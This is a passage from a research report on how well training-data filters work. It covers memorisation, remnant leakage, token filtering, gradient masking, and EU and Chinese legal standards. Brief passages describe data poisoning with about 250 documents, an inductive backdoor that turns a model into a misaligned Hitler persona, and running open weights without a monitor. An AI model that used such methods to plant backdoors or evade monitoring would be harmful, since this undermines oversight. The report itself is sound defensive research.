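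To estimate recall, outsiders need figures from the developer. A January 2023 order in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, quoted by FindLaw, required Deal Genius to disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample, and the number of documents it produced from that sample. The same three figures for a training corpus would let anyone calculate an upper bound on the number of misses. With an estimate of how many targets the filter removed, they could also calculate a lower bound on recall.

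The calculation is only as reliable as the sampling and the labels, so ideally an independent auditor would draw the sample and check the labels under a confidentiality agreement. Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* describes an August 2026 order from a federal court in California on statistical sampling of private subscribers' prompts and the AI system's outputs. A court could use a similar procedure for a training corpus, though the sample would have to be much larger if the targets were as rare as in the example.

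## What a model learns from the data that gets through

How much leakage matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A model usually has to see a private detail several times before it can repeat it, but it can learn the basics of a language from the small amount of text a filter misses. A model can also work out some facts that no training document states, and even a filter that catches every targeted document isn't enough to prevent that.

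### How often a model must see a text to repeat it

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by planting texts in training data. The researchers trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For half of these models, they added book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions to the training data. They chose at random which texts to plant and how often, from once to 256 times, so they could compare each planted text with similar ones the model had never seen. The table gives results for models trained on 100 billion tokens.

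| Planted text | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from three tests | 1 | The models answered those questions more accurately |
| Wikipedia passages | 4 | The larger model predicted the passages measurably better |
| Wikipedia passages | 16 | Verbatim recall began to appear |
| Invented biographies | 16 | The larger model recovered a missing detail almost every time, if the prompt gave most of the others |
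| Chats | 64 | The larger model matched a description of a user to the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time |

These results do not give a single threshold. The models recovered far fewer biographical details when the prompt contained only the person's name, and they memorised some types of detail better than others. Wei and colleagues also used simple tests, and better prompts might reveal memorisation after fewer copies.

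Memorisation depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. When the same texts appeared equally often in a larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, the models memorised nearly all kinds of them less well. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on them throughout. A filter's misses therefore matter more in the final stages of training, when developers also tend to repeat their best sources.

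Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the corpus. This seems to conflict with the dilution result, possibly because they enlarged the model along with the corpus, while the dilution result compares models of the same size. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise from fewer copies, which may cancel out the dilution.

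Removing exact duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues planted differently worded versions of each biography, and the models could still supply the personal details. When there were many versions, the larger model was better at supplying the details from the name alone than it had been after seeing exact copies. Someone whose address appears in twenty different articles may therefore be more exposed than someone whose address appears in one article copied twenty times.

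Memorising a document is different from learning a skill. Planting test questions in the training data mostly did not improve the models' answers to other questions from the same tests. On one test, the models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues did find gains on unseen questions when they added equivalents of half a test's questions, so the result may depend on the test and on how much similar material the model sees.

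### Languages learned from remnants

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was an early sign that a model can learn a broad ability from the data a filter misses. OpenAI filtered the training data for English documents, but some of them contained short passages of French. Rathi and Radford recount that the model could still produce basic French when the prompt called for it.

A more accurate document filter would not necessarily have prevented this. An English article that quotes a French sentence is still an English article, so a document filter should keep it. If such quotations make up one token in 10,000, a trillion-token corpus contains 100 million French tokens from them.

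In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how text that a filter misses affects a model. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and let a chosen share of the Spanish pass the filter. Even a small share made the models much better at predicting Spanish. A filter with 99% recall let through about seven million Spanish tokens, and the resulting model learned noticeably more Spanish than one trained on no Spanish.

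This test overstates the effect remnants would have in most corpora. Spanish made up over half of the original text, so the 1% of it that the filter missed was more than 1% of what the model was trained on. A language is probably also easier to learn from scraps than a specialised subject, because almost any French sentence gives practice in the same grammar and common words, while a particular laboratory method may appear in only a few documents.

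### Removing medicine by document or by token

Rathi and Radford measured how much models learn about a subject from the text about it left in ordinary documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens.

Labelling single tokens by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers built the token classifier in three steps:

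1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and selected 600 features for medical subjects.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one feature, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
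3. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it tell a computer virus from a biological one.

On web pages, the token classifier had an F1 of 0.894 and the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941. The token filter was nevertheless far more effective. Rathi and Radford compared the filters by their compute slowdown:

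slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

The F1 scores give the opposite ranking because they measure different things. A document classifier is right to keep a mostly non-medical page, but the model still learns from any medical sentences on it.

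Predicting text is only a proxy for medical ability, so the researchers also gave the largest models medical exams. Token filtering and document filtering both lowered scores on two of these exams to about the level of guessing. On open questions about health, token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Filtering barely worsened answers to ordinary, non-medical requests.

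Token removal also made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. These models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate the tokens it trained on from those it didn't, so it may not need to understand medicine to recognise a medical question.

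### Small labelling errors and larger models

The 7,000-fold slowdown depends on good labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the token classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in twenty would raise that to about 15%. Small increases in error made the filter much less effective, while further increases did less additional damage. A developer may therefore gain more from improving a good classifier than from making a similar improvement to a poor one.

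If the classifier can't improve, the developer can still lower the threshold and use a larger model, as described earlier, but this has a bigger downside when data is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied quality filters and found that with enough compute, models did best with no filter at all. Even low-quality pages helped when the alternative was to repeat a smaller set of better ones. The paper didn't test filters for hazardous subjects, but the harmless text that those filters remove would presumably have similar value.

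Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models got larger in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but the researchers warn that this trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

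The trend continues at least a little further. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But every target document in this test had a correct label, so the filter missed nothing it was meant to remove. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether large models can learn from a few missed samples.

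The trend is also measured relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In a summary of the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for safety, because a filtered model that lags far behind an unfiltered model of the same size may still be better at virology than a smaller unfiltered model.

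### Confining what the model learns

Because labels are never perfect, some researchers no longer try to keep all target text away from the model. They train on it, but steer what the model learns into parameters that they can delete afterwards. Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking. A gradient is the adjustment that training calculates for each parameter, and masking it leaves that parameter unchanged. The method works as follows:

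1. The researchers reserve a small part of each layer for the target category. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as a target, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
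4. On all other text, every parameter can change.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Any Spanish that the classifier missed falls under step 4, so in principle it could change all of the model's parameters. In practice, it mostly changed the reserved ones. Once labelled examples have made those parameters good at Spanish, the model uses them for unlabelled Spanish too, and training adjusts them the most. Researchers call this absorption.

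To measure how well absorption works, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had therefore reached the rest of the model, compared with 100%, by definition, under ordinary filtering.

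The share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was at most 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging because larger models otherwise tend to learn more from a given number of missed documents, but models used in practice are often thousands of times larger than these.

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their masking method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strictly filtered one. It also learned more slowly overall, a loss equivalent to about 5 or 6% of training compute.

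Masking made knowledge of biology about as hard to restore as filtering did. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match the unfiltered model. The model trained with the strict filter needed the same amount, and the one trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million. A model that had its knowledge suppressed after training by a common method needed only 13 million.

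A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues for this family of methods by claiming that a capable model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled documents whenever those facts help it predict the rest of the training data. One reader objected that leading developers will probably choose whichever method reduces performance least, and that this favours filtering. The objection is fair when labels are accurate, but weaker when the classifier misses a large share of the targets, because filtering may then achieve little.

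#### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues measured how little filtering can achieve. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, which the developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and on four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one test, they deleted half of the labels and treated the unlabelled text as harmless when filtering.

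A filter with a recall of about 50% left the model predicting the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training, a setback of only 15% of a training run. With GRAM, the figure was 60%.

GRAM's advantage might be smaller in practice. The researchers deleted labels at random, so the labelled and unlabelled documents were alike. Real classifiers tend to miss unusual documents, and the modules may absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as a subject for future research.

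#### DETER and the text needed to catch up

The advantage of DETER, the method described earlier that suppresses a subject during pretraining, grew considerably with model size. For Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, with 113 million parameters, DETER only tripled the amount of medical text that a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, it increased that amount more than 20-fold.

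In absolute terms, the larger model needed little data to catch up. It took about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a short book, after ordinary document filtering, and 2.1 million with DETER. Catching up was measured by how well the model predicts medical papers, which partly reflects their style and format, so a model can catch up on this measure without learning much medicine.

Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed roughly 900 times as much text to catch up on biology, so 100,000 tokens is not a general threshold. The two experiments used different models, texts and training schedules, and nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed to the gap.

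### Unsafe images from filtered training data

An image generator may produce unsafe content even when a filter has removed every unsafe picture it can detect from the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. They labeled the images with a classifier and defined "unsafe" broadly, to include violence, nudity, hate, weapons and self-harm.

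Each finished model generated images from 10,000 prompts. Of these, 9,000 were meant to draw out unsafe content and 1,000 were harmless.

| Training images | Share labelled unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million, with all labelled unsafe images removed | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million, unfiltered | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million, same share unsafe | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million, same number unsafe as in the unfiltered set | 9.6% | 26.2% |
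| 8.6 million, with unsafe images repeated | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a much higher rate of unsafe outputs in a dataset of one million than in one of nearly eight million. A filter with constant recall should therefore limit unsafe outputs about as well for a larger dataset as for a smaller one, but this does not hold for the poisoning attacks described earlier.

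On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe material it had trained on. Filtering therefore mainly affected users trying to get unsafe images. It did not measurably reduce image quality.

Removing all the labelled images cut the overall rate only from 20.6% to 16.6%. The classifier may have missed some, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter dataset, keeping an image only if four different classifiers all judged it safe. The rate fell to 13.6%. To check whether the cause was their training images, which other AI models had generated, they also trained on 1.5 million real web images that had passed the original filter. The rate rose to 23.1%.

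Unsafe images that the filter missed probably account for a small part of the remaining rate. Most of the other three classifiers judged 1% of the supposedly safe images to be unsafe. In the main experiment, raising the unsafe share from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to the rate, so the missed 1% might add three or four. The stricter filter reduced the rate by a similar amount.

Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the rest to composition, in which the model combines safe elements into an unsafe picture. A model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid could presumably draw a stabbing. Their results by category partly fit this explanation. The rates for nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the training images, as expected if a model needs such images in training to produce them. The rates for hate and self-harm, which depend more on context,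 did not clearly vary with the share of unsafe images.

The text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, also contributed. Friedrich and colleagues used encoders that other developers had trained, so their image filter had no effect on what the encoders had learned. The fully filtered model's rate was 14.7% with a standard encoder called CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to ignore unsafe meanings.

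The benefit of filtering also shrank after further training. When the researchers trained the fully filtered model on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the training made the model more capable and its images more realistic, so it became better at producing whatever the prompt requested.

The percentages depend on which classifier is used to label the images. For the fully filtered model, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3%, but the main datasets ranked in the same order under all four.

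### Working out facts that the filter removed

Text models can combine permitted material too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically. Let D be the harmful documents and Θ the trained model's parameters. If a filter removes all of D, and D is statistically independent of the remaining data, then

I(D; Θ) = 0

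where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The parameters then reveal nothing about those particular documents. They may still support the harmful task, because the model can learn relevant facts and skills from safe data.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact that no single document states. The researchers hid the identities of five large cities behind code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances from these cities to known ones. The training data included about 5,000 distances for each hidden city, with random error added. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify a hidden city from a nearby one.

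The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there. GPT-3.5 answered correctly (France and French food) more often than a comparison based on shuffled names, although the questions contained none of the distances and the model wrote out no reasoning. It did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, which suggests it had worked out the city during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

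A filter that searched for "Paris" next to the code name would have found nothing to remove. But the experiment was not very realistic. The hints were plentiful and made up all of the extra training data, and the model's earlier training had already covered Paris extensively. Connecting a new name to a familiar place is easier than reconstructing a laboratory method that was absent from the training data. The models were also unreliable, and failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task.

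Later studies found similar inferences in other settings. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier in their training to explain new examples. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a liking for Wagner, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography but did not individually identify him. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checks documents one at a time would have no basis for removing any of the 90.

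Combining facts is harder when the facts are new to the model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could combine a newly taught fact with a familiar one but failed to combine two newly taught facts without writing out the steps. The ability also seems to need a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on simple two-step questions about birth years. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question.

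The strongest models do better with facts they know well. A forum post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, without writing out any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

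These limits apply to models that must answer at once. A model that can write out its reasoning can take many more steps, and may derive facts it could not work out without writing. Rathi and Radford see some benefit in this, because a model that has to reason at length about a filtered subject produces more text in which a monitoring system could detect the attempt. That helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a monitor.

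## What laws and safety commitments demand of a filter

Every filter misses some of its targets, so whether a filter satisfies a law or a safety commitment depends on how many misses the rule allows. Some rules require only reasonable effort, and a developer can meet them with a filter that misses a lot. Others cap the share of bad items in the corpus, forbid particular items once someone has identified them, or limit what the finished model may do.

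| Duty | Example | Misses tolerated | Recall needed | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable effort | EU guidelines on scraping personal data | No fixed number | As high as current tools reasonably allow | Left to the developer |
| Maximum rate | China's corpus standard | Up to 4% of a sample | Depends on prevalence, and can be zero | Left to the developer |
| No known item | Copyright opt-outs, child abuse images, erasure requests | None among the items someone has identified | 100% of those items | Left to the developer |
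| Result in the model | Developers' safety frameworks | Any number, if the model stays within the limit | Whatever achieves the result | High enough to keep the model useful |

These rules seldom limit how much harmless data a developer may remove. A developer who fears liability can therefore lower the filter's threshold and accept poor precision. The mistaken removals then harm the model's users and the people whose writing is removed.

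### Reasonable effort in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A large web crawl always picks up some of this data. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu, 2026) points out that a strict reading of the prohibition would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful, because no filter catches all of it.

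The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposed a more lenient reading in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are a draft for private companies that train generative models on scraped data. The EDPB expects filters at two points:

- **Before collection**, developers should define precise criteria and filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions and location data, if they can be sorted out. They should also skip websites that structurally contain sensitive data, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt.
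- **During and after collection**, developers should use regular expressions or similar tools to remove details with a fixed format, such as phone and social security numbers. Where feasible, they should anonymise or pseudonymise the rest, or replace it with synthetic data.

These methods are poorly suited to special categories of data. A diagnosis has no fixed format, so a regular expression can't find it. Skipping patient forums removes the densest sources of health data but leaves in, for example, a hotel review where a guest mentions having epilepsy.

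Filters also help a developer establish a legal basis for scraping. Most companies rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data, and safeguards can decide the outcome. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no protective measures, so it cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a developer of a text model uses only freely accessible material that people have plainly made public, respects copyright opt-outs and limits memorisation. The EDPB says this developer would generally pass the test.

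### From search engines to training corpora

For sensitive data that gets past the filters, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The case concerned people who wanted a search engine to remove links to pages with sensitive information about them. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator must examine the results for a person's name when that person asks, but does not have to check every page in advance.

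The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover training data if four conditions hold:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer collects special categories only incidentally, as a residue, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the data includes special categories, and so to prevent their collection.
4. The developer takes measures, within its capabilities, to stop the sensitive data from spreading.

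Under the fourth condition, developers must filter before collection, delete special-category data as soon as they identify it, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, filter the model's output and keep monitoring it. They must also check these measures regularly, keep up with the state of the art and be able to show that the measures are "relevant and effective".

The EDPB gives no error rate. Suppose that ten million documents in a corpus mention an identifiable person's health. A filter with 90% recall leaves one million of them, and a filter with 95% recall leaves 500,000. The first developer could still comply if no better filter was within reach and it had documented its checks. The second could be in breach if it had never tested its filter or had ignored requests for deletion. (The figures are invented.)

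Showing that a filter is effective requires deliberately searching the retained documents for health data. The draft's second condition rules out intentional processing, and the EDPB does not explain whether an audit sample counts. The third condition becomes harder to meet as classifiers improve, because a developer with an accurate detector can no longer say that it was impossible to tell what the corpus contained.

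#### Objections to the draft

Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs question the comparison with search engines in Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026). A search engine can undo the harm to one person by removing a link, but a developer cannot remove one person's data from a trained model, and an output filter only hides it. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the output filter. It is weaker for a detail that appears on one obscure page, since the model will probably never learn to repeat it.

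Privacy World also argues that the EDPB asks developers for precise criteria and filters while conceding that developers cannot know in advance what an untargeted crawl will collect. In its view, this creates a process standard, under which compliance depends more on a defensible record of diligence than on a demonstrable reduction in harm. That fairly describes most of the draft, although the words "relevant and effective" suggest a test of results. Without a measure of effectiveness, a regulator will find it easier to check a developer's records than the filter's results.

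Others disagree about how strict the draft should be. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, wants the EDPB to state that scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal. It also criticises the draft for excluding data brokers who scrape for many purposes, since no one would then apply the recommended checks before collection. Zyte complains in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the EDPB would turn robots.txt, a rudimentary 30-year-old standard, into a legal barrier. Zyte has an obvious interest because it sells web scraping services, but it reasonably doubts whether a website's robots.txt file expresses the wishes of the people mentioned on the site. The EDPB also says that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

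The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB may still change the text before adopting it.

### The Digital Omnibus and residual sensitive data

The European Commission wants to put a similar tolerance into the GDPR itself. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would add an exception for special categories of data in AI development. Under the proposed wording, quoted in a document from the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), developers would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If they still found some in a dataset or a model, they would have to remove it. If removal required "disproportionate effort", they would instead have to protect the data, which according to ztfr.eu means keeping it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

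Under this wording, a developer must remove data only after identifying it. Auditing the retained documents carefully therefore creates work that a developer who never samples them mostly avoids. Unless regulators enforce the duty to avoid collection, the exception could discourage the measurements that would reveal a weak filter.

The meaning of "disproportionate" is also unclear. Deleting a known document from a dataset takes almost no effort, while removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining. The difficult case is in between, when a sample suggests that, say, a million documents in a corpus of a billion still contain health data, but the developer doesn't know which ones. A large language model could find many of them by reading the whole corpus, but this may take more computation than the training itself. The proposal doesn't settle whether a developer must do that.

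In a joint opinion of February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the aim of an exception for incidental and residual data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they also asked for improvements, including a clearer scope.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since tightened the text. In mid-2026, ztfr.eu described four changes under discussion there:

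- The exception would cover only data that remains incidentally and residually.
- Developers could skip deletion only if it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate.
- They would have to check regularly that their safeguards worked.
- They would have to document the safeguards and their results throughout the system's life.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies would have to delete any special categories of personal data they find or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. Regular checks and documented results would partly remove the incentive not to look for such data. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

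Most of the criticism concerns another article in the same package, which would confirm that companies may process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The privacy group noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the profits of AI companies would typically outweigh people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council added merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Filtering personal data helps a company pass this balancing test, so if noyb is right, the article would weaken one of the main reasons to filter.

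None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart two weeks before the Council agreed.

### Private messages and the pledge to Ireland's regulator

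A promise to exclude data by source is much easier to keep than a promise to exclude it by content. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced promises of both kinds on 4 December 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. Several companies had planned to train models on data that the agents extracted from private messages. The commission told them that this would break the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote to the user would probably not know about it, and the companies committed not to do it.

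To keep this promise, a company only needs to know which connection each piece of text came through. Its own software can label the text when the agent opens the mailbox, and the filter can drop everything with that label. Recall should then be close to 100%, regardless of the messages' content or language. Precision doesn't matter much, because the company has promised to exclude harmless messages too.

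The filter is likely to miss copies that lose the label. If a user pastes an email into an ordinary chat, the software has no record that it came from a mailbox. An agent may also summarise a message in a report that the company stores elsewhere. It is unclear from the commission's statement whether the pledge covers such copies. A company could test its own system by sending marked messages to dummy accounts and searching the training data for them.

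Several companies also committed not to train on special category data. That promise is harder to keep because health information can appear in a shopping list or a question about insurance, so the company needs a classifier that examines the content, and the classifier will make errors. Dropping everything from connected health apps is easy, but it misses special category data that appears elsewhere. The commission did not name the companies or publish an error rate, and said its talks on special category data were continuing.

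### A maximum rate in China

China sets numerical limits in TC260-003, a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 for companies that offer generative AI to the public. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random from the whole training corpus and checks them by hand, and at least 96% must pass. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. The successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard that is formally a recommendation. It took effect in November 2025 and reportedly keeps the same minimum sample size and pass rate.

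In a corpus of one billion documents, a failure rate of 4% means 40 million bad documents. That is 40 times as many as the example corpus used throughout this report contains before any filtering, at a prevalence of 0.1%. A developer with that corpus could skip filtering altogether and still meet the standard, because the sample would contain about four bad documents and the standard allows 160.

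The recall that the limit requires depends on how common the bad items are. If the filter removes no harmless documents, p is the prevalence before filtering and t is the permitted rate, then:

minimum recall = (p − t) / (p × (1 − t))

| Prevalence before filtering | Minimum recall for a 4% limit |
|---|---|
| 4% or less | 0% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 96% |

The limit therefore tests whether a corpus is mostly clean. The sample is large enough for that, since a corpus with a true failure rate of 5% would pass only about once in 500 attempts. The same sample is of little use for rare and dangerous material, because even if 4,000 sampled items were all clean, a corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 750,000 bad ones.

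TC260-003 also requires developers to run keywords or classifiers over a random tenth of the corpus, and at least 98% of the items must pass. The result depends heavily on the tool. The keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of an ordinary web corpus, mostly harmless pages, so a developer using a list that broad would fail. If the developer had already removed everything the list flags, the corpus would score 100% regardless of how much the list had missed.

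The standard requires tests of the model as well as the corpus. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Testing the model is sensible because a corpus can pass with millions of bad documents in it.

### Copyright opt-outs

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the owner has to do this in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. A developer who relies on this exception may infringe copyright each time it copies a reserved work. Filtering out 99% of reserved works is no defence for copying the rest, although in practice an owner has to discover the copy before suing.

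The filter therefore needs 100% recall, but courts are still deciding what belongs in the category. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. The picture was on the website of a stock photo agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. It did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable, but suggested that they might be, since AI can now read ordinary language. The higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 because he had not shown that the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy, could process a reservation written in ordinary language. The general exception therefore covered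 LAION as well. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A filter's recall depends on which objections count. Suppose 1,000 websites object to training, 600 through robots.txt and 400 only in their terms of use. A filter that reads robots.txt perfectly has a recall of 100% if only machine-readable files count, and 60% if written terms count too. Under the higher court's reasoning, whether written terms count depends on the technology available when the developer made the copy. Language models can read terms of use far better now than in 2021, so a developer who crawls today cannot safely assume that the 2025 ruling protects it.

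The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other appropriate machine-readable signals. Developers can implement and test these commitments, but the code does not bind courts, which may take a broader view of what the law requires.

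The EDPB has added to the uncertainty by treating respect for opt-outs as a factor in data protection law. Privacy World objects that data protection authorities are in no position to decide whether someone has infringed a private right, and that the AI Act puts the EU's AI Office in charge of supervising these opt-outs. A civil court, the AI Office and a privacy regulator could then each judge the same missed opt-out, each with its own view of what the developer should have done.

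In November 2025, a Munich court also held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce, ruling for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies and held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover them. On this view, a developer most needs high recall for widely copied works, but a filter that acts on the owner's website is likely to miss copies on other sites.

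### Child abuse images and erasure requests

Laws against child sexual abuse images are among the closest to zero tolerance, but many punish only knowing or intentional possession. US federal law makes it a crime to possess such images knowingly, with a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A developer who unknowingly downloads one among billions of pictures has probably not committed this offence, but may commit it by keeping the image after finding it.

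A developer's duty to filter grows with what it knows. Matching against hash lists can catch close to 100% of the images that investigators have already catalogued, and a developer who skips this inexpensive check will find it hard to claim it didn't know about them. After the 2023 audit of LAION-5B, people who had kept a copy of the dataset could no longer assume it was clean.

Precision matters less here than the number of false alarms might suggest, because a developer can delete everything the classifier flags without reviewing it. The five million false alarms in the earlier example would be too many to review, but deleting them would lose one image in a thousand.

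Erasure requests are similar, except that the person concerned identifies the data. Under the EDPB's draft, developers should delete special category data from their datasets when a request gives a "plausible indication" that the data falls under the prohibition. The EDPB also suggests opt-out lists where people can explain, even before the crawl, how to recognise them on particular websites. Developers do not have to collect extra information just to identify people.

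A filter can easily achieve 100% recall on an erasure request that gives a web address, because it only has to find one page. A request to delete everything about a person also covers pages that misspell their name or never mention it, so no regulator can expect the same result. Either kind of request is fully effective only if it arrives before training starts. The EDPB accepts that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model, and asks instead for output filters and, in the longer term, "unlearning" methods if they become reliable.

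### Limits on the finished model

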